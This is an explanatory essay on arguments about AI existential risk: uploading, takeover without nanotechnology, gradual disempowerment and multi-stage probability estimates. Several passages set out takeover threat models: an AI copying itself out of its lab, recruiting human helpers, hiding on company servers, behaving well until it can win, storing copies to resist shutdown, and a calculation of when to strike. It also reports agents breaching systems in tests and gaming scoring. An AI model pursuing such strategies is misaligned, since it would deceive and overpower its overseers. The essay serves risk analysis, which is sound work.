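Even a perfect emulation might not give anyone immortality. Schneider and Mandik, in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, ask whether a person could survive the total replacement of their parts. Suppose a scanner copied your brain without harming it. You would still be here, and the copy would be somewhere else, thinking it was you. If you were then about to die, the copy might not be much comfort. People who identify a person with a pattern of memories and character think both would be you, at least at first. People who think survival requires the same continuing brain think the copy is someone new.

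The interviewee in Nautilus' *Would you have any cosmetic neurology done* also doubts that silicon can be conscious, and suggests finding out by replacing parts of a living brain with chips. But if a chip did exactly what the original part did, the person would say the same things as before, including that they were conscious, whether or not they were.

These questions matter a lot to someone who hopes to be uploaded, but they matter little for AI risk, because an unconscious emulation of a brilliant scientist could do the same research as a conscious one.

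### Uploading as a route to superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom discusses whole brain emulation as one of several possible routes to superintelligence. The others are artificial intelligence, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks of people and machines. If emulation turned out to be impossible, that would rule out one of these routes. This would have mattered more in 2014, when emulation looked like a way to get human-level intelligence without first understanding how intelligence works.

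Developers have since built very capable language models by training them on enormous amounts of text, without having to scan anyone's brain. Asimov Press notes that these models work without sharing the brain's architecture, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings. None of Jones's obstacles applies to them, and he treats progress in AI as a separate matter. In his later review he doubts that current AI is close to an all-powerful oracle, but he takes its economic effects seriously.

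If emulation did come first, the danger would be different. The core case is about AI with goals that nobody intended, whereas a faithful emulation would have the goals of the person scanned, though an unfaithful one might not. Another commenter on the Eon essay asked whether an imperfect upload would lose its human values before its abilities, which would make it dangerous.

Some people work on emulation because they are worried about AI. Eon says it wants people to "flourish in a world with superintelligence", and the Asimov Press essayist first took up the subject hoping that brain data could make AI share our values, but is now less certain of this because AI is developing so quickly. If they are right that emulation could make AI safer, its failure would leave us with one fewer defence. But the research could also speed up AI. According to Live Science, Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed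 to the new fly map, said that the fly's nervous system could inspire designs for more efficient artificial systems.

A critic could still try to reject uploading and dangerous AI for the same reason. In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn questions whether AI can reach human-level intelligence. He attacks computational functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is what it does, not what it's made of, and says this view also underlies the "uploading fantasy". If it's false, a computer that behaved exactly like you might have no mind. But the core case for AI risk is about what AI systems can do, and a system without a mind could still find security flaws in a power grid. To undermine both uploading and the case for AI risk, Cogburn would need to show that computers can't match what brains achieve, not just that they would achieve it without a mind.

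## Could AI overpower humanity without nanotechnology?

Bostrom's story of nanofactories all over the world and Yudkowsky's story of "diamondoid bacteria" made nanotechnology prominent in arguments about AI risk. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, now on the website of his institute, MIRI, describes an AI that gets access to the internet, orders biological materials, and bribes or persuades someone to combine them without knowing who the customer is. The result is a crude nanofactory, which builds the machines that spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

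Yudkowsky uses this lower bound to illustrate a more general claim, that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest connection to the world could easily gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". He usually chooses nanotechnology as his example because people have analysed in some detail what it could do. If that analysis is wrong, the example fails, but the general claim could still be true. The same essay mentions other dangerous abilities that don't need nanotechnology, such as hacking enough computers to build a smarter AI, or treating people as "manipulable machinery".

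### What nanotechnology does in these stories

Killing people is the easier part of what the nanomachines do, since humanity already has weapons that can kill enormous numbers of them. The harder part is keeping the AI running afterwards. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people supply. If an AI killed everyone with a virus, the power stations would eventually stop and the AI would shut down. Yudkowsky's nanomachines solve this problem because they run on sunlight, take their raw materials from the air, and could build whatever the AI needs. An AI that had them could do without miners, electricians and chip factories almost immediately.

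Nanomachines would also let the AI's industry grow very fast. If an industry doubles in size every d days, growing by a factor of G takes

T = d × log₂(G)

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. That would take ten days for nanofactories that copy themselves daily, but ten years for robots and ordinary factories that double in number every year. Even a yearly doubling would be far faster than the growth of the world economy, which currently takes more than twenty years to double.

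Ten days would give people very little time to respond, even if they detected the microscopic machines. So nanotechnology also makes a takeover without warning more believable. This matters to Yudkowsky's wider argument because he thinks most of the danger comes from having to give a powerful AI the right goals on the "first critical try". A slower takeover might give people time to find and correct a mistake, but not if the AI hid its intentions until it was sure of winning.

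Anyone who argues that an AI could overpower humanity without nanotechnology therefore has to explain what other weapon it would use, how it would avoid being switched off, and how it would keep its computers running afterwards.

### Numbers instead of inventions

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, tries to show that AI could defeat humanity without any superhuman inventions. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He first summarises what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", which include hacking, manipulating people, making money and designing weapons that could defeat any army. He then supposes that AI systems have none of these to a superhuman degree, and can only do what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer.

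The AIs' main advantage is that there are so many of them. Training an advanced AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Anyone who has just trained such a system therefore has enough computing power to run a great many copies:

number of copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky takes his estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036. He gets several hundred million copies of the system, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, until there were billions of them.

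Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number of copies. If each copy used a hundred times more computation than he assumes, there would still be several million, more than the number of people in the US military. But several million remote workers would be much less of a threat to eight billion people than several hundred million would, so his argument is weaker if human-level AI needs that much computation.

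People could also unplug the servers, and Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, which would need a site where nobody could shut them down. He suggests that they could use money, threats or promises to recruit human allies, who would rent buildings and servers for them. Or they could run on a company's computers while making it look as though the machines were doing ordinary work. Once they had a safe base, they could build up military equipment or take control of equipment that belonged to others.

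In the version Karnofsky considers most likely, though, people would do most of the work for the AIs. Companies would run huge numbers of them because it was profitable, and would gradually let them operate robots, vehicles and perhaps weapons. The AIs would mostly behave well while their numbers grew. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which rebels hold off until enough of them can act together to have a chance of winning. He expects some warning signs, but says people can go from grumbling to fighting quite suddenly once they think they can win.

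None of this requires new physics or even superintelligence, but it does require the AIs to take the same side. Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument and leaves it for other essays to justify. He says it wouldn't help if rival companies and governments had their own AIs, because what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with humans. That's true if the AIs cooperate against us. But AIs with different goals, such as covering the Earth in solar panels or in paper clips, have no obvious reason to help each other. If half the AIs fought for us, the relative size of the two sides would be very different.

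The AIs wouldn't need to agree about everything to cooperate. Human rebels often hate each other and still cooperate until they have won. Copies of a single model might also have the same goals, and there could be hundreds of millions of copies.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky returned to the question in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises the story in a review on Astral Codex Ten.

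Sable gets a copy of itself out of the company that made it and starts collecting money, computers and human helpers, some of whom believe they are in a romantic relationship with it. It could kill everyone at this stage, but it doesn't, because nobody would be left to maintain the data centres. Instead it secretly spreads a disease that seems mild at first and later causes cancer. People give Sable more and more computing power to look for cures, and let AI do the work of those who are too ill. Eventually Sable becomes superintelligent. By then it can manage without people, because it has either nanotechnology or enough automated factories and robot workers, "whichever happens faster".

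In 2025, even Yudkowsky told a story in which nanotechnology is optional. Sable, the AI in the story, can use robots instead, but it then has to keep people alive and cooperative for much longer while it acquires the robots.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would happen this way. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that they want to show that the most intelligent being around would have many ways to win, including some that no human has thought of. The reviewer agrees, and compares us to young children who plan to trap their parents in a room so that they can eat ice cream, but will fail because they don't know what it would take to trap an adult.

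The comparison works for planning and experience, but parents have other advantages. They're bigger than their children, they own the house, and their children depend on them for food. An AI on somebody else's server is more like a parent who is already locked in and has only a telephone. The parent would probably still get out, since a five-year-old is easy to persuade, but would need one of the children to open the door.

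Alexander takes AI risk seriously but finds the Sable story needlessly dramatic. It begins with an invented technique that suddenly makes Sable much more intelligent, which he thinks was added to make the rest of the plot work. He also sees little need for elaborate schemes to get an AI onto the internet or into a factory. People raised such obstacles in 2005, but by 2025 he expected investors to compete to build thousands of automated factories for AI.

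Alexander prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. In it, a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) passes the company's internal tests and goes on sale. People gradually hand it control of the economy because doing so makes commercial sense. This scenario requires neither a plague nor nanobots, but it does require people to make a long series of decisions in the AI's favour.

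### Could AI survive without us?

Richards, an AI researcher at McGill University, and three colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that these stories underestimate how much AI needs people. They point out that before AI could manage alone, it would have to automate mining, global shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres, internet cables and the supply chains that connect them. Robots have improved much more slowly than software, which anyone can copy almost instantly.

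Richards and colleagues therefore expect a superintelligence to protect us, because it would depend on us as we depend on the plants that produce our oxygen. They also say that fully automating the economy would take a long time, and that each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" where people could intervene. They accept that extinction is possible, but consider it too unlikely to be a global priority.

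Other sceptics doubt that an AI could conquer the world even with human helpers. Advanced weapons need factories, materials and years of testing as well as clever designers. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production. An AI that paid its helpers would need money, and governments can freeze bank accounts. If it used a human figurehead, it would depend on that person's loyalty. If it openly controlled some territory, other countries could blockade it. Even Vladimir Putin, who has an army, a large economy and nuclear weapons, can't easily impose his will on a neighbouring country.

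These problems are serious for an AI that starts with nothing and has to build up its power in secret, but much less serious for one that people have already put in charge of factories, banks and military drones. People won't freeze the accounts of an AI that manages their bank unless they realise something is wrong.

The dependence argument also rests on a temporary situation. An AI that needs people has a reason not to kill them, and it could be helpful for as long as it needed them, as Sable is. That reason disappears once AI is self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing their own population without human labour. If a plague killed every human, these systems could repair their machines, keep their power plants running and go on expanding.

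Yudkowsky and Soares don't think humans would stay useful to an AI for long. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the book's website, they write that a human and a chess program working together play better than a human alone but worse than the program alone. Another page, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, says that some horses survived the arrival of engines because they were still useful or because people loved them. An AI might keep us for the second reason, but only if it cared about us. The chess example is less convincing than the horses, because playing chess doesn't require physical work such as replacing a broken transformer. Human electricians will remain useful until robots can do their work.

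But an AI might not wait until it had replaced all its human workers. In an online discussion titled *AI alignment*, the commenter jimrandomh argued that it could act against us before it controlled chip factories, as long as it was confident that it could get them later. Refuelling power plants could also wait, perhaps for a long time, if only the data centres were still using electricity. The AI would have to weigh the risk of losing its human workers against the risk that people would switch it off or build a rival AI while it waited.

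A simple calculation shows how this choice might look. Suppose an AI has a chance q of succeeding if it acts now. If it waits, there is a chance r that somebody stops it first, and otherwise it has a better chance s of succeeding later. Waiting is the better strategy if

(1 − r) × s > q

With invented values of 20% for q and 90% for s, the AI should wait unless the chance that someone will stop it is above about 78%. An AI with few robots would therefore usually have good reason to wait.

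The calculation also implies that if monitoring gets good enough, an AI that would otherwise have waited may decide to act early. That's still an improvement, because its chance of success is then only 20%, but a failed attempt could kill many people. An AI that overestimated its chances might also act early, no matter how much it still needed us.

Even if AI never became self-sufficient, its dependence on us wouldn't necessarily keep us in control. Slave owners controlled people whose labour they depended on, and we have cut down a great deal of forest even though we depend on plants for oxygen. In Carlsmith's version of the core case, the catastrophe is humanity's permanent loss of power, which could happen while people were still repairing the AI's electricity cables. Richards and colleagues give a good reason to think that AI wouldn't kill everyone soon, but that reason applies much less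 well to a takeover that leaves us alive.

Their point about checkpoints is stronger. Building millions of robots takes a long time, and governments could stop or restrict it at any stage. But they might not. According to Rodriguez's write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Kokotajlo expects enormous pressure to build a robot economy run by superintelligence, because whoever had one first would gain unprecedented economic and military advantages. He thinks this leads to takeover and extinction by default, and gives humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of a better future that includes international agreements on AI.

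The robot economy could grow through many separate decisions, without anyone having to approve all of it at once. A company might automate one warehouse to cut its costs, and a government might order robot factories because a rival country had them. Each decision could be sensible and still make AI a little less dependent on people.

### Losing power without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law, and even a dictator needs enough people to cooperate.

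Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every job. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI make its decisions. As more companies do the same, workers lose their wages, and with them most of their influence as customers. The government gets most of its taxes from AI companies and has less reason to care what its citizens think. The companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. Culture changes too, as AI produces more of what people read and watch and becomes the friend or adviser they talk to most.

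In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have little say in what happens. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can no longer afford necessities. This could end in extinction even if no AI planned to harm anyone.

The argument doesn't involve nanotechnology or a sudden jump in ability. It differs from the core case because it doesn't require AI with goals that nobody intended. Every AI in the story could do exactly what its owner asked. The argument therefore supports the claim that AI is an existential risk, but it gives no further reason to expect a hostile takeover. People may disagree about whether the milder outcome is a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues say it would be an enormous loss because humanity could no longer choose its own future,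 but someone who mainly cares about comfort might not mind much.

Another difficulty is that people would probably fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough workers expect AI to make them powerless, they may strike or vote for restrictions while their labour and votes still matter.

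Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they argue that competition will displace those who hold out, and that AI could make it harder for people to organise. Competition isn't always irresistible, though, since many countries banned child labour even though it was profitable. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that governments passed those laws when they still needed their citizens, and that a similar law against replacing people with AI would have to come early. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, but he doesn't promise that it will end well. A society in conflict might regulate AI badly or hand more power to it to win.

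### What changes without nanotechnology

All of the alternatives to nanotechnology ask more of the people involved. The speeds in this table are rough guesses, and the scenarios overlap.

| Scenario | What replaces human labour | Speed | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomachines | Machines that copy themselves | Days or weeks | Give the AI a little unwitting help |
| Huge numbers of human-level AIs | Human allies at first, then robots | Months or years | Run AI on a vast scale and fail to shut it down |
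| Sable | Robots or nanotechnology | Years | Rely on AI in an emergency |
| Handing over the economy | Robots and automated factories | Years or decades | Build them and put AI in charge |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI in most jobs | Years or decades | Keep choosing AI over people |

Without nanotechnology, a takeover would probably be slower, and people would see much of the preparation, since a robot factory is a large building that needs power and deliveries. The takeover would also depend far more on what governments and companies decided to do, so humanity would have more chances to prevent it. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal argues that human researchers are many decades away from nanofactories. If that is even roughly right, and if AI can't speed this up much, people who expected everyone to drop dead without warning should become less worried.

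There is still some reason to worry, because people could see a hostile AI's preparations without recognising them. A robot factory built for a hostile AI would look exactly like one built for a helpful AI. For years the main signs of danger might be rising profits, better medicine and cheaper goods, and anyone who wanted to stop the preparations would have to ask people to give these up.

A slow takeover also changes which policies make sense. The reviewer in The Argument thinks the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares' case is the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Waiting for proof of the danger is reckless if that can happen, but if AI will need years to build its own industry, there is a stronger case for watching it closely and tightening the rules as evidence comes in, provided that someone follows through.

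Events in 2026 provide some evidence about the early steps of a takeover. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. So AI agents can enter systems without permission, cooperate in large numbers and persuade people to donate money. These results don't show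 that AI can keep control of the systems it enters, sustain a long and dangerous conspiracy, or run a power station. They also don't show agents trying to take over. METR thought the main purpose of the Hugging Face attack was to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI responded to further incidents by pausing training of its latest models in September, the Associated Press reported, though the models it had already released stayed in use.

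## Is the case a chain of too many uncertain steps?

Even if AI could defeat us without nanotechnology, several other things would have to happen first. Someone would have to build a very capable system, its goals would have to be bad for us, and the people in charge would have to miss the danger or ignore it. A critic can find each of these plausible and still doubt that all of them will happen, which is a better objection than ridicule.

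### How doubts multiply

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second, given that the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Each added step multiplies the argument's probability by a number no greater than 1, so it never makes the conclusion more likely and nearly always makes it less likely. If an argument has five steps and each has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole argument has a 59% chance of holding (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At 80% per step, the chance is 33% with five steps and only 11% with ten. So someone can be fairly confident of every step and still have good reason to think the conclusion is probably false.

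People often miss this because detail makes a story more convincing. Suppose you ask one person how likely a city is to close its main bridge next year, and another how likely it is that a flood will damage the bridge's foundations next year and the city will close it. The second person may well give the higher figure, because the flood explains why the bridge would close. But a closure caused by a flood is still a closure, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

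Readers can make the same mistake with stories about AI takeover. The story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes an escape, human helpers and an engineered disease. These details make it more vivid than the bare claim that AI could defeat humanity, but also less likely, since AI could defeat us in other ways. One workable example is a good reason for a reader to change her mind if she thought AI had no possible way to win, but it shouldn't worry her much more if she already accepted that there were some ways.

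The roboticist Winfield (2014) applied this kind of doubt to the whole case in a Guardian article, *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*. He argued that we may have a problem if we build AI that equals humans, if it comes to understand how it works, if it then makes itself superintelligent, if it starts to consume resources, and if we fail to pull the plug. He wanted people to be cautious, but he thought this outcome was improbable.

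Carlsmith's version of the case doesn't require two of these steps, AI understanding its own workings and AI making itself superintelligent. A critic who objects that the case has too many uncertain steps therefore has to check that the conclusion depends on all of them.

A few weeks later, Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, compared AI risk to the risks of faster-than-light travel. He said that if someone described enough nightmares that could follow from inventing it, you might forget about climate change and want to stop the research at once. By then you would have stopped asking whether anyone could invent it. The comparison shows how a vivid story can hide its weakest step. But nobody is close to building a faster-than-light engine, while several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence, so the first "if", that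 someone can build it, now deserves a much higher probability than the comparison suggests.

### Five chances to survive

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog assigned probabilities to a chain like this in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were far too certain, and listed five things that could save us. He estimated the probability of each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones had failed.

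| What could save us | Chance that it does | Chance that nothing so far has |
|---|---|---|
| We never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them well enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat us | 20% | 2.6% |

He therefore estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He calls himself an optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he thinks you are much more likely to die this way than in a car accident.

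None of the five stages is about uploading, and nanotechnology could matter only in the last one. For that stage, Bentham's Bulldog says that an AI might need experiments it couldn't run discreetly, or that there might be no cheap technology capable of killing everyone. Someone who found these doubts persuasive enough to give AI a 60% chance of being unable to defeat us would halve his total to 1.3%. He lowered his own estimate of that chance from 30% to 20% after learning that an AI model could probably run on a PC.

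If he had given each of the two alignment stages a 50% chance of success instead of 70%, his total would have been 7.2%. On his figures, then, a fairly small disagreement about training would change the result more than a large one about nanotechnology.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump no better than a 50% chance of passing each one. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. With two stages left at 50% each, his chance of winning would have been 25%, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 75%.

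Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online encyclopedia entry, uses Silver's forecast to explain a mistake that Yudkowsky named. Silver's original 2% may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The mistake was more likely in the odds he gave the later stages. A candidate who has won four difficult contests is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so he should have better than even odds in the fifth. Even when forecasters say they are assuming the earlier wins, it is hard for them to change their minds as much as they would if they had seen those wins.

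Some of the stages may also be unnecessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight. People also prefer moderate probabilities. They feel overconfident giving any step 98%, so they say 80%, and anyone who divides a claim into enough steps can make it look unlikely. Arbital adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to keep adding stages. Yudkowsky advises never reasoning this way.

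Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied to Bentham's Bulldog with an example that uses the same trick to get a high estimate of the danger. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive the first year, then the second, and so on. If you have no particular opinion about 2093, a 99% chance of surviving that year may sound reasonable. But if you assign 99% to every year, the chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century comes to 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

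An example with invented figures shows how much the later stages can depend on the earlier ones. Suppose people will have five opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. We don't know whether we live in a careful world, where people miss each opportunity 10% of the time, or a careless world, where they miss each one 90% of the time. If the two worlds are equally likely, the chance that people miss any given opportunity is 50%, and multiplying five of these chances together gives about 3%.

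That calculation is wrong, because each miss is evidence about which world we live in. If people miss the first opportunity, the chance that the world is careless rises from 50% to 90%. The chance that they miss the second is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

| Opportunity | Chance of missing it, given earlier misses | Chance of missing all so far | The same, if every chance stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
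| First | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| Third | 89% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| Fourth | 90% | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| Fifth | 90% | 29.5% | 3.1% |

Multiplying the numbers in the second column gives the correct answer, about 30%, which is nearly ten times the naive one.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and said that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier stages had failed. The dispute is about whether he adjusted them enough. His reasons for optimism about better alignment methods include steering an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding the behaviour we want). But reinforcement learning is part of the ordinary training that this stage assumes has already failed, so Harms accuses him of counting the same evidence twice.

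This criticism seems right, but correcting the mistake still leaves the estimate far below Yudkowsky's. Suppose Bentham's Bulldog decided that the failure of ordinary training would mean alignment was probably harder than he had thought, and so lowered the chance that better methods would work from 70% to 40%. His total would double to 5.2%. If he also concluded that companies which had deployed misaligned AI would be slow to respond to near misses, and lowered the chance of a timely response from 60% to 40%, the total would rise to 7.8%.

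### Estimating anyway

Yudkowsky's second example of the fallacy was an estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them) would work. He called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016), who made the estimate, pointed out that he had made each probability depend on the earlier ones, as a footnote in his original post explained. He also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had passed a threshold he set in advance, so he hadn't been looking for a low answer.

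He also didn't think he had left out any good alternatives. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect a frozen body are so toxic. That left uploading, which is nearly a prerequisite for his version of cryonics but not for the core case for AI risk.

jefftk conceded part of the criticism. He agreed that it's hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. The first version of his model also had so many catch-all categories that failure "for other reasons" came to 75%. But he said that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will complete a purchase by estimating each step, and do much better this way than by guessing the final figure. Two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails.

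Someone who refuses to multiply the probabilities of each step still has to estimate the overall risk somehow. If you simply state that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, you have made implicit judgements about alignment and about how people would respond, but nobody else can see them. Bentham's Bulldog wrote his judgements down, so Harms could identify the ones he disagreed with.

Harms would prefer two stages: we might not build superintelligence, and if we do, things might still turn out fine. This avoids double counting and keeps a ban, which MIRI hopes for, separate from the danger that would justify it. But the second stage then hides most of the disagreement. Harms says that anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of doom if we build superintelligence is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog gives slightly under 3%, and to discuss whether that's too low, they would have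 to go back to training, near misses and the rest.

### Many routes to disaster, and to safety

Another common reply is that the case is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes to disaster would be enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that the disaster is then at least as likely as the most likely route, whereas in a conjunctive model, where every condition must hold, it is at most as likely as the least likely condition.

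Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, agrees with critics who complain about specific stories with "lots of burdensome details", but thinks the solution is to consider more stories. In the standard story, a single research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The book chapter he summarises also covers AIs that are dangerous without being superintelligent, several ways for an AI to become independent, and scenarios with many AIs.

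This is a good reply to someone who thinks that refuting one takeover story refutes the danger. It's a weaker reply to the whole conjunction objection, because most of the routes share some conditions. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that powerful AI has goals that would lead it to try to take over. Suppose also that such an AI would have four independent ways to win, each with a 20% chance of working. At least one would work 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), so the total risk would be about 18%. With ten ways to win, the risk would rise to 27%. But adding more ways could never raise it above 30%, because an AI without those goals wouldn't use any of them.

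If there are ten ways instead of four, and nanotechnology is one of them, ruling it out lowers the risk very little. If there are only two, ruling it out nearly halves the risk, from 10.8% to 6%. So the number of alternatives matters a great deal to someone who doubts nanotechnology, but not to someone who mainly doubts that AI will have hostile goals.

Some dangers don't require even that condition. Harms mentions that people could use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, or that we could gradually lose power to AI that outcompetes us. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 8% chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment. If we simply add this to his 2.6% figure, the 8% makes up about three quarters of his total risk.

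A long list of routes can mislead people, just as a long list of stages can. If you name ten ways for AI to kill everyone and give each a modest-sounding 5%, you get a 40% chance that at least one happens, even if the right figure for most of them is close to zero.

There are also many ways for humanity to survive. The five stages in Bentham's Bulldog's estimate are five of them, and any one would be enough. A risk estimate based on a list of ways to survive will be too high if the list is incomplete, and one based on a list of ways to die will be too low. Nobody can assign a sensible probability to all the possibilities that nobody has thought of.

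Each side can also split the other's steps into smaller ones, as Harms does with the near misses. For a near miss to save us, he says, an AI has to do something scary, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, those five steps give a 33% chance, not 60%. The earlier criticism applies here too, because Harms uses his opponent's arithmetic. People who had united and won would be much more likely than average to support a ban, so the later steps should get more than 80%.

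### Could people stop it along the way?

Critics often see the steps as a reason for hope, because each one gives people a chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. They quote its shortest version, the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer: "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, suggested that if an AI tried to exterminate people, they would notice and switch off the computers. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, though he worried mainly about malicious people using it.

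Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after we had passed several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes dangerous.
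3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people can prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity by making the right decisions.

The conclusion is only that people *can* prevent the disaster. Most people who worry about AI agree, since they wouldn't campaign for a ban if they thought the disaster was impossible to stop. To show that the risk is low, a critic also has to argue that people probably will act. But whatever leads them to miss one chance to intervene, such as competition or the hope of profit, may lead them to miss the next.

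Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists weak. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, or find unknown software flaws and hack into military networks without anyone granting it access. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, and could prepare by storing copies of itself in many places or making itself so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos.

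They base much of this on the definition of superintelligence. Anything that met the definition would be much better than us at hacking and persuasion, but we can't infer from the definition how quickly it could get control of factories. The checkpoints could also come in a different order. Companies could automate most of the economy with AI much less capable than a superintelligence, in which case people would reach that checkpoint while they could still outwit the machines.

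Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about people choosing not to build superintelligence in the first place. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. The danger could be hard to recognise, because new abilities sometimes appear in AI models unexpectedly, and methods for looking inside the models can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Cooperation could be hard too. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory joined it.

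OpenAI's pause in September 2026 suggests this is a little too pessimistic, since a company will sometimes stop after a bad enough scare. But one company's temporary pause is far from the worldwide ban that Bentham's Bulldog imagines after a near miss.

Bentham's Bulldog points out that people closed nuclear plants after Chernobyl. Harms answers that many plants stayed open and countries are still building new ones. He expects a disaster such as an AI-designed biological weapon to make governments shut down civilian research and then race each other to build superintelligence. Asked how bad a warning would have to be, Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that an AI's first murder or a long-running criminal enterprise might be enough. That seems optimistic, since people could easily treat a single murder as a fault in one company's product.

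### Is the case unfalsifiable?

All these figures are guesses, and it would help to have something to check them against. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no way to do this. The three men founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it is the closest thing the AI safety community has to a standard argument. They expected a book with that title to be full of evidence, but found that it wasn't.

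Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that has passed some tests; they don't demand that anyone produce a hostile superintelligence as proof. If a theory about how AI learns makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and none about the weaker systems that come first, nobody can find out that it's wrong until it's too late.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay objected to the idea that only empirical evidence should count. Arguments can give us knowledge about things that haven't happened. Astronomers can predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth because their theory of gravity has already made many correct predictions. Barnett and colleagues find this kind of support missing.

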